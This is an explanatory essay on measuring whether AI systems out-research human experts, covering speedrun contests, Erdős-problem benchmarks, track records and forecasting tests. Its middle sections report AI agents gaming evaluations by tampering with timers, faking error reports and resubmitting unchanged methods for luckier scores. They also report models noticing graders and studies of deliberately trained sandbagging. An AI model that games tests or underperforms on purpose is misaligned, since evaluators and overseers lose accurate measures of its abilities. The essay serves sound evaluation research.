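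### Contests against a public record and against colleagues

A cheaper way to find strong human opponents is to use a contest that people are already trying to win. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, 38 contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. AI agents had earned four of the recent records by April 2026, according to a note by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do.

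METR (July 2026) used the speedrun to introduce a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which agents and people produce the same improvement. Agents are often better value on smaller budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly. They then stop finding new ones while people continue to, so a laboratory gets more from people when its budget is above the horizon.

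To draw the human curve, METR asked two prolific contributors how long six of their records had taken. They reported 142 hours for a total speed-up of 9.8%. After checking this against an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models work from a record set in March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each. The horizons ranged from $0 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300. METR estimates that the speedrun has taken about $250,000 of human labour, so the agents contributed little by comparison.

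These dollar figures depend heavily on a guess about human time. If 1% costs a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. METR's two contributors also left out much of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas. METR considers the comparison between models more reliable than the dollar amounts, but the top two models switch places in the $1,000 case.

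Opus 5.5 may already be too capable for this measure. On four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, it did better than the experts at lower cost throughout, so the curves never crossed. METR had anticipated this and wrote that if it happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research. These results cover only four tasks, each run on one chip, so they fall far short of that condition.

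Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs each time it releases a model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and is asked to make it run as fast as possible. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026, which Anthropic describes as going from "super helpful to superhuman in under a year".

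But Opus 4.8, a later model than Mythos Preview, improved the NanoGPT record by only about 1.5%. The main difference is probably the starting point. Ordinary code contains many inefficiencies that a fast worker can remove one after another, while the NanoGPT code had already been through 78 records. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and recommends comparing models with each other and with the human instead. However, the human stopped after eight hours, so that comparison doesn't show what a person could do with more time.

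Time limits matter even more in a contest that Anthropic researchers ran in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents a small language model with one of ten known faults, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they say. The agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the fault without making the model less capable. For seven of the ten faults, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

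The humans, however, submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents tried about 150 methods per fault, saw every score and built on one another's work. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, and that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers in the field. Picking the best of 150 also inflates the agents' score. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, random measurement error would make the top one look about 2.6 standard deviations better than average.

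The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models, so their gains were not just noise. When Chen and colleagues gave 30 new agent teams a human idea to start from, those teams did no better than 30 teams that chose their own direction. For problems like these, with a fast and fairly trustworthy score, this comparison is better evidence about the value of human guidance than the contest itself, because both groups of teams could iterate.

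### How a score can be too high

Someone still has to check that a contest entry followed the rules, even when its quality is measured rather than judged. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the task does not permit. In early versions of METR's NanoGPT test, agents tried to control the clock and report a false error. METR had to rewrite the task so that a protected program did the timing and scoring.

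Other cases are harder to classify. One agent in the same test froze part of the network as soon as the error came within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time only because the agent had tuned the trick so closely to that particular target. METR considers such tricks a special case of reward hacking. The speedrun's maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable but would have rejected these versions as brittle. He judged that about half of GPT-5.5's measured speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth keeping.

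The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a measured result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. R&D World reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

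Each of these choices has its own bias. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that dropping such attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. METR did not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. Its post also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, because METR had seen sensitive information.

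TasteVal had much less trouble with rule violations. An AI auditor read every run, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked each submission it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the four strongest models and up to 10% of those from weaker ones, most often for training on data reserved for checking. Jaffe and Sherburn credit the low rate partly to careful prompts and task design. But the auditor ran on Opus 5.5, the same model that won, and checking only the flagged submissions by hand can catch false alarms but not violations the auditor missed. As systems improve, spotting a disguised violation may become as hard as recognising a good idea, and the checker's ability would then again limit what the contest can measure.

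Some agents cheat by exploiting noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 submitted methods, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Noise can also inflate results even when an agent isn't trying to cheat. In METR's runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress on NanoGPT, but they had kept whichever version happened to finish fastest, and the improvement disappeared when METR re-ran their final programs many times.

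Scores are also inflated by contamination, which happens when a model has already seen solutions to the problem, usually in its training data. METR first started its agents from a NanoGPT record of November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had added later. GPT-5.5 never mentioned any, but its changes closely resembled three later records, and METR couldn't prove whether it had remembered them or thought of them itself. METR then moved the start to March 2026, because none of the models could name any records set after that date. It still doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on the speedrun.

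Keeping tasks secret is a good defence against this, but it also means outsiders can't check whether TasteVal's eight tasks resemble real AI research, or whether a better expert would have found them easy.

### How a score can be too low

A model may be able to do much more than it shows in a test, sometimes because of how the testers ran it. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. On TasteVal, Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 when set to think briefly, which was clearly worse than the expert baseline. It scored 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum effort, the last apparently better than the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to produce at least 200,000 tokens of reasoning between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. It began writing down numerical predictions in advance and listing conditions for cancelling a run. Its efficiency rose by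 another 38%, although the interval runs from a 14% loss to more than a doubling.

An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the chip, and an average expert run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and submit the attempt with the best validation score. If the results of separate runs followed a normal curve, the best of 32 would be about two standard deviations above the average run.

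But 32 runs use 1,280 chip-hours where the expert used 40, so compute would no longer be equal. Comparing the two sides at equal cost is natural for a company deciding whom to hire, while equal compute is the more natural basis for deciding whose experiments to run. TasteVal chose equal compute, which fits the chip shortage that forecasters expect. Even with equal compute for experiments, a model could still do far more thinking between them.

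A score can also be too low because of sandbagging, when a system deliberately performs below its ability. A system might do this because AI companies have promised to tighten their safety measures once a model can automate AI research. A first check is to look for signs that a model knows it is being tested. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model look through 16 runs each by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable wrote about a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of its runs, usually when deciding to follow the stricter reading of a rule. Astra never mentioned being in a test, but this method can only detect what models write down.

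Researchers have trained models to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, to measure how well this can be detected. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations of the task often restored the hidden ability. The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well. Examining their internal workings was more promising but could also be fooled.

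Training was again the most effective method. One correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know how capable the model is can use the score after training either way.

It is less clear that this would work for a superhuman AI researcher, because a human demonstration can't show work better than the best human's. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for higher scores without showing it an answer, could often recover hidden abilities too. A contest with a measured result provides such a reward. On TasteVal, however, each final score takes up to 40 hours on a chip to compute, and once a model has trained on the eight tasks until it does its best on them, they are no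 longer new problems for it.

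## Track records: judging by accumulated results

Contest problems stop being useful tests once models have trained on them. Ordinary research constantly supplies new problems, and an observer can count how often a system's answers turn out to be right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explained why such a count can persuade someone who understands none of the work. He asked how a novice, such as a juror listening to two scientists who contradict each other, could have good reason to trust one more than the other. If an AI system's work is too advanced for the best researchers in the field to judge, they are in much the same position as the juror.

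Goldman's answer relies on claims that a novice can't check now but can easily check later. When Goldman wrote, only someone with the right training could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such claims right must know something that novices don't, and novices can establish this without learning what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor cures a patient with one medicine chosen from tens of thousands.

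Goldman also considers other kinds of evidence. A novice can listen to the experts argue, but he can't assess most of their premises, and a smooth debater may seem better informed than she is. He can look up their credentials, but these only reflect the opinions of other experts. He can also ask who has an interest in the answer. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Most announcements of AI breakthroughs come from the company that built the system, so they call for the same caution, although a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false.

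The novice can also count how many other experts agree, but this only helps if those experts think for themselves. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her acceptance of a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 80/20, or 4. A second expert who is just as reliable and judges independently multiplies them by 4 again. A disciple who repeats whatever she says would have agreed with her whether or not the claim was true, so his agreement leaves the odds unchanged. Copies of one AI model are more like disciples than independent experts, so agreement among a thousand of them may be little more evidence than the opinion of one.

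Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, though he concedes that novices can rarely get hold of them. Some philosophers have objected that a novice would need expertise to apply any of these criteria properly. The objection hardly matters for eclipse predictions, which anyone can check by looking, but it matters a good deal for research, because somebody has to decide what counts as a success and how hard it was to achieve.

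### Counting every attempt

Suppose a laboratory compares its AI system with its best researchers on ten questions, and the system does better on nine. Statisticians use the sign test to work out how surprising this would be if the two sides were equally good. Each comparison would then be like a coin toss, and the probability of winning at least k out of n would be

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

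where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n comparisons the system wins. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, of which ten contain exactly nine wins and one contains ten. The probability is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. Winning 15 out of 20 has a probability of about 0.021, so a longer record can be nearly as convincing with a much lower win rate. Researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. The test uses only who did better each time, so it gives no idea of how much better.

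The calculation is unreliable if the laboratory hides failures. Suppose the system and the human researchers are equally good, and the system wins nine of 18 comparisons. The probability of winning at least nine by chance is 0.59, but if the laboratory publishes the nine wins and only one loss, readers will calculate 0.011. Hiding two losses can be enough to mislead them. A record of nine wins in 12 has a probability of 0.073, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold, but if two of the three losses are unpublished, readers will again calculate 0.011. The laboratory can get the same effect without hiding anything if it decides after the attempts which questions belong to the comparison.

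The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint about AI results in mathematics in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises his complaint by calling announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also objected that developers often leave out the cost and the number of attempts, that outsiders cannot tell how much human mathematicians helped, and that part of a solution may already have been in the literature. To meet these objections, a sound record would need a list of problems fixed before the first attempt, a report of every attempt and its cost, and checks by someone other than the developer. It would credit the system only for what it contributed itself.

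Even a complete record needs careful reading when one side can make thousands of attempts. Suppose ten excellent researchers each have a one in ten chance of solving a landmark problem in a year, while an AI agent has a one in a thousand chance per attempt. The researchers will solve about one such problem a year. Ten thousand agents making one attempt each will solve about ten and fail about 9,990 times. Anyone who sees only the landmark results will think the AI system is ten times better, although each of its attempts is a hundred times less likely to succeed than a researcher's year of work.

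In mathematics, an AI system's successes may be all that matters, because software can often pick out the correct proofs and a failed attempt uses little more than thinking time. In AI research, failed attempts also use up scarce chips, so a long list of successes is weaker evidence of a superhuman AI researcher than it looks.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, built their benchmark to meet most of these conditions. Bloom runs a website that collects the many mathematical questions Paul Erdős posed. From the 652 still open, he selected 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. He included a conjecture only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human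 help. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so software can check the proof.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's rate is far lower than the summer's announcements might have suggested. The result is also weak evidence that Astra is better than the others. A sign test counts only the problems on which two models differ, and if Astra and another model were equally good, Astra would win both of those problems with probability 0.25.

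Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra try again, less systematically, with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. One was the first problem on Bloom's list, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős once called perhaps his first serious problem. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on two of the five, in two of four attempts on the 1931 problem, and in one of three attempts on each of the remaining two. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures. The original run solved two problems for roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together solved five for over $220,000.

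If OpenAI had made these attempts privately, it could have truthfully announced five solutions, including one to the oldest problem on the list. The success rate in the controlled run was 3%. Across all attempts on the 61 conjectures with a full tally, 14 of 192 succeeded, or about 7%, and ten of those 14 successes came from two problems.

Comparing any of these figures with human results is harder. Each problem was open, so solving one means doing better than everyone who had tried it before. But nobody recorded how many people had tried or for how long, and Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. His new list avoids this by favouring problems that have had a lot of attention. The list is still unfair to people, because it contains only problems they hadn't solved. They have solved many others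 on which nobody has tested Astra under the same conditions, and Astra might have failed to solve some of those.

Since August 2026, people and AI systems have faced the same 68 conjectures, which makes the list more useful for comparing them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 by 29 October, and attributes many of these solutions to a single release by OpenAI. That release didn't follow the benchmark's rules on cost or number of attempts, but OpenAI didn't choose the problems. Later models may learn published solutions in training, so Epoch AI plans to drop solved problems for those models, leaving them a smaller and probably harder set.

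Fixing the list in advance also helps with the judge's ceiling, because Bloom had to judge how interesting the questions were, which is probably easier than judging how good an unfamiliar answer is. But a system gets no credit for finding a better question than any on the list. Adamczewski and Bloom point this out and quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it "much more difficult" to discover the right statement than to prove it.

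### What Lean checks

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones and a few basic assumptions, or axioms. The kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, but that check isn't limited by a human judge's ability.

The surrounding software still has to guard against cheating. A model could make the conjecture trivially true by redefining a word in it, or add an axiom that assumes the result. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker that accepts a submission only if its statement and definitions are identical to their trusted copy and its proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The checker then runs the whole proof through the kernel again, where the model can't interfere.

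People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier system that tried all 353 Erdős statements then in one public library and resolved nine. One of the nine depended on the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third. A Lean proof can also fail to match the article that accompanies it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that having Lean proofs did not mean that all ten results proved what they claimed to, though he thought they were holding up so far.

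Requiring proofs in Lean can also make a system look worse than it is. A model may find a correct argument but run out of budget while translating it into Lean, especially if it has to rebuild standard results that Lean's library lacks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page argument that became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether it contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small tweak that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell an important idea from a repackaged one. They could give only a first impression of whether Astra's repeated proofs of the same result used different arguments. They think its four proofs of one conjecture contain three distinct arguments.

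### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's own releases have moved part of the way towards a sound record. *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented OpenAI's attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians, so readers could count the failures. In August, OpenAI described the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* as a selection. Noam Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but the company didn't disclose how many, an omission the programmer Simon Willison also noticed in *1st August 2026*. In September, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, without naming them, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't check claims made without proofs.

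On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that there were roughly 4,000. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, which could be too low or too high as a success rate. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems, which would make 9% too low. Some of the published proofs may be wrong, which would make it too high. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems, so even an exact rate would be hard to interpret.

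The reported computing use has a similar gap. The average published result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription service. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the total, including failures, would be about 32 hours per family of results.

Before the release, OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the group had urged AI companies to publish promptly, to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI published compute estimates and the number of problems it attempted. It didn't name the model and, according to International Business Times, didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how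 much guidance they contained. Most results came from one fixed procedure, but two of the most striking did not. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is connected with how prime numbers are distributed, and the other is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem.

OpenAI released Lean versions of many proofs but not all, and warned that some of the others could contain errors. It promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. This helps build a track record, because in a year or two anyone will be able to count how many of the unformalised results needed repair and how many could not be repaired. If few were beyond repair, that would give some reason to trust the company's next batch before anyone has checked it, which is how Goldman expects a novice to use a track record.

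Mathematicians are also unhappy about how fast results arrive. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports fears that it will be hard to judge the value of hundreds of results from a closed model and to decide who deserves credit, and that checking the results may take far longer than producing them did. In TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*, published at the end of October, academics describe the releases as a "giant bomb" and the pace as "psychologically taxing". Altman answered that humanity deserves fundamental knowledge and that OpenAI should not withhold it.

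A correct proof may be of little use to other mathematicians until someone understands it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that people have not yet properly "digested" Astra's five Erdős proofs, and they regard Bloom's informal explanations as placeholders until human experts write full papers. Bloom found the solution to the 1931 problem easier to follow after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases. People judge a human mathematician's career by the ideas others took from it as well as by the number of theorems, and so far there is little evidence about whether mathematicians take ideas from AI proofs.

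### Whose discovery was it?

Outside mathematics, there is no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks proofs, and it can be hard to say even what a system discovered. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had made the first discovery at the company's new molecular biology laboratory, where AI agents read the literature and propose hypotheses and human scientists test them. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), a Japanese translation of an article by James O'Donnell, reports that after 21 hours, 950 agents had picked out a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this particular pattern before, and compared it with the patterns that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

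Some biologists were angry. One wrote that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. It is harder to establish what the enzyme does and then make it do something useful. A biologist who found only the pattern would probably not get a headline, so a track record that compares AI systems with scientists has to give both the same credit for the same step.

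A group in Copenhagen raised a more serious objection, saying that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, New York Times, September 2026). If the agents had access to any of those findings, the discovery belongs at least partly to the group. The group's account doesn't prove that they did, since scientists have often reached the same finding separately. Anthropic could test this by giving the same task, databases and prompts to a model that it had trained before the group shared anything. If that model found the pattern too, Claude would have a much better claim to the discovery.

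Mathematicians can search for earlier proofs in print, but nobody outside an AI company can search what users have told its models. As scientists discuss more unpublished work with AI systems, it will be harder to know which discoveries the systems made. The laboratory's record would also need to list the hypotheses the experiments didn't support, because a confirmed pattern is much less impressive if it was one of several hundred guesses.

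### Waiting to learn what mattered

Software can check a proof in hours, but it may take years to find out whether a result was important, and NeurIPS reviewers' scores for the papers they accepted did not predict later citations. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a verdict that takes five years will be about a system that nobody uses. Goldman allows novices to extend trust from proven experts to the people those experts have trained, and a laboratory could similarly assume that a new model is at least as able as its predecessor. That is usually a fair guess, but a new version can be worse at some things. Mowshowitz, for example, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra understands its users badly.

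Researchers have tried to avoid the wait by going back in time. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, gave a language model the research literature up to June 2023 and asked it for ideas on ten AI topics. He then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between then and December 2025, using software that measures how similar two texts are. A matching paper's impact score is

h = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

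where citations run from 0 for the least cited paper to 1 for the most cited, and venue is 1 if the paper appeared at a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or 0 if no paper is similar enough.

Jiang compared 100 ideas from a version of the model that looked up earlier papers with 100 from a version that didn't. The first set had an average HindSight score of 0.297 and the second 0.119, but an AI judge rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those the judge considered more novel tended to get lower HindSight scores, with a correlation of −0.29.

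Jiang concludes that AI judges overrate ideas that merely sound new, but the result could equally come from HindSight's design. An idea that nobody else has pursued matches nothing and scores 0, however good it is. Jiang acknowledges this bias and considers it acceptable for measuring how well a system anticipates real research. It is a severe flaw in a test for superhuman researchers, because the ideas that only they would have score 0.

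The scores are also crude. The median idea in the better set got 0.403, almost exactly what a barely cited paper at a top conference would earn, so HindSight mostly measured whether an idea resembled some conference paper. The gap between the sets also depends on how much similarity counts as a match. The better set led by a factor of only 1.1 with a looser threshold and 3.8 with a stricter one.

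HindSight also suffers from leakage, where information from after the cutoff reaches the system. The model Jiang used was trained on text up to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. He describes those six months as a safety margin, but a margin would protect the test only if the training data ended before June. One of the successes he highlights is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter came out in August 2023, so the model's training data may have included it. Both versions ran on the same model, so leakage doesn't obviously explain the gap between them, but it could have raised both scores.

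TastyBench, a small benchmark from late 2025, uses citations to test how well AI models judge research ideas, not how well they produce them. It ranked 38 papers on training language models to reason by how quickly each had gathered citations in its first 15 months. It then asked AI models which of two papers' core ideas was more promising, and combined the answers into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally bad at predicting the real order. The papers dated from early 2024, so the models could have learned in training which of them became popular. That makes their failure more convincing, but it would make a later model's success much less so. Citations also reward famous authors, fashionable topics and easily reusable code, so a model might learn to predict them without improving its research taste.

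The most ambitious proposal is the Einstein Test, by the computer scientist David Harel and colleagues. A committee would choose a historical breakthrough, such as special relativity in 1905, and give an AI system only the knowledge available before then. Human experts would act as its research assistants and supply the results of any experiment that was possible at the time. The system would pass if it reached an equivalent or better theory. Unlike a citation count, the test uses discoveries whose importance is already well established.

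Running this test would be very difficult. Today's language models have all been trained on text about Einstein, so somebody would have to train a new one only on text from before 1905. There is far less of that text than a modern model learns from, and the new model might fail for lack of training data. The committee would also have to describe the problem without giving away the answer. One example in the proposal is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, but hardly any physicist was asking about that before special relativity predicted it. Discoveries on this scale are also rare, so a test would include too few attempts for a sign test to be of much use.

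Another way to limit leakage is to use unpublished results, as Kirgis and colleagues did with two NeurIPS submissions. First Proof does this in mathematics, using problems from its contributors' own research that they had solved without publishing the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The organisers didn't have to wait years for the answers, but each round required new secret problems and a lot of refereeing, and they could only ask questions that a human had already answered.

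## Predicting the results of experiments

Unlike First Proof, a forecasting test can use questions that nobody has answered, because an experiment supplies the answer. A person and an AI system each predict what the experiment will show, and the result shows who came closer. Goldman's eclipse example works the same way, over a longer time. As in a measured contest, the judge's ceiling doesn't matter, because nobody has to understand the winner's reasoning. A system that correctly predicted that a strange training method would cut a model's error by 4% would get full credit, even if no researcher could understand its reasons.

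Forecasting also seems close to research taste. A researcher with few chips can't test all her ideas, so she has to guess which ones will work. If she guesses well, she wastes less compute on failures.

### Sealing the forecasts

The organisers first fix a pool of experiments, such as everything a laboratory plans to run next month, and draw a random sample from it. Each description has to be precise enough that two people would run the same experiment from it. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, checked this by having two models carry out the same 66 ideas. The results were nearly the same in 58 cases. Most of the big differences came from vague ideas, or from one model stopping a run early.

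Both sides then submit their forecasts before anyone runs the experiments. The instructions must specify exactly what to forecast. A prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) asks for the median result of a single run, rather than an average over several runs or a best case. It also bans web searches and tells the model not to infer anything from the names or order of the experiments, or from the chance that somebody has already run them. Human forecasters would need the same rules.

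Someone other than the forecasters should run the experiments, since a forecaster could steer an ambiguous one towards the predicted result. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had a separate AI agent run the experiments without ever seeing the forecasts. He then deleted the agent's submitted results and reran its evaluation on a machine it had never used.

### Marking a forecast

For a yes-or-no result, each side gives a probability, and the marking has to reward honesty. A proper scoring rule is a way of marking probability forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score:

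Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an experiment has a 70% chance of working. If she says 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 1, it rises to 0.30. In general, someone who believes q and says p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Averaging the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome would not be proper, because the forecaster above would expect 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1, and so would do best by claiming to be certain.

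Suppose a researcher and an AI system forecast whether each of three changes will cut a model's error by at least 1%. The researcher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, and the system gives 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Only the first change works. The researcher's Brier score is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.167, and the system's is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36) / 3, or 0.137, so the system wins even though it did worse on the third change. If the first change had failed too, the researcher would have scored 0.300 and the system 0.403. Because one result can change who wins, a real test needs far more than three experiments.

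When forecasts are numbers, such as a model's final error, the marker can score them by their average distance from the results. A forecaster minimizes her expected distance by giving the median of her probability distribution for the result.

### How well do people forecast?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first benchmark for predicting the results of AI research, and compared AI models with experts on it. They took pairs of methods from the same conference paper, removed the results, and asked which method had won on most of the paper's tests. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs had come out after June 2024, when the training data for their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. GPT-4.1 got about half of the pairs right. When it was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and given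 a tool for searching earlier papers, it got 77% right.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, then judged 45 of the pairs. Their majority vote got 22 right, or 48.9%, while the system got 29, or 64.4%. Tossing a coin would do at least as well as the system about 4% of the time.

The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and there is little sign that they did more than guess. Their answers matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic after seeing the results, and those five together got 60.0%. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs each, the luckiest would average about 69%, so the best experts' score is no evidence of skill. The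 system therefore beat people who were at or near chance.

The questions also came from published papers. Researchers usually report that their own method won, so a system might learn to spot which method they were promoting. Wen and colleagues looked for 289 such shortcuts, and their system's accuracy held up reasonably well on 255 of them. The system also got 63.6% on 33 pairs from unpublished projects. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

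In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) had already reported that AI models did better than human experts. According to Wen and colleagues, however, the models only had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results, which even a small model could learn to do with more than 80% accuracy.

The strongest human forecasts that AI has been compared with are in social science. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects and 119,330 American participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer each version of a survey as invented Americans would, and predicted the effects from the differences in its answers. These predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are harder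 to beat than a typical individual's because people's errors partly cancel. An earlier version of the paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. The predictions were also accurate for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization doesn't explain the accuracy.

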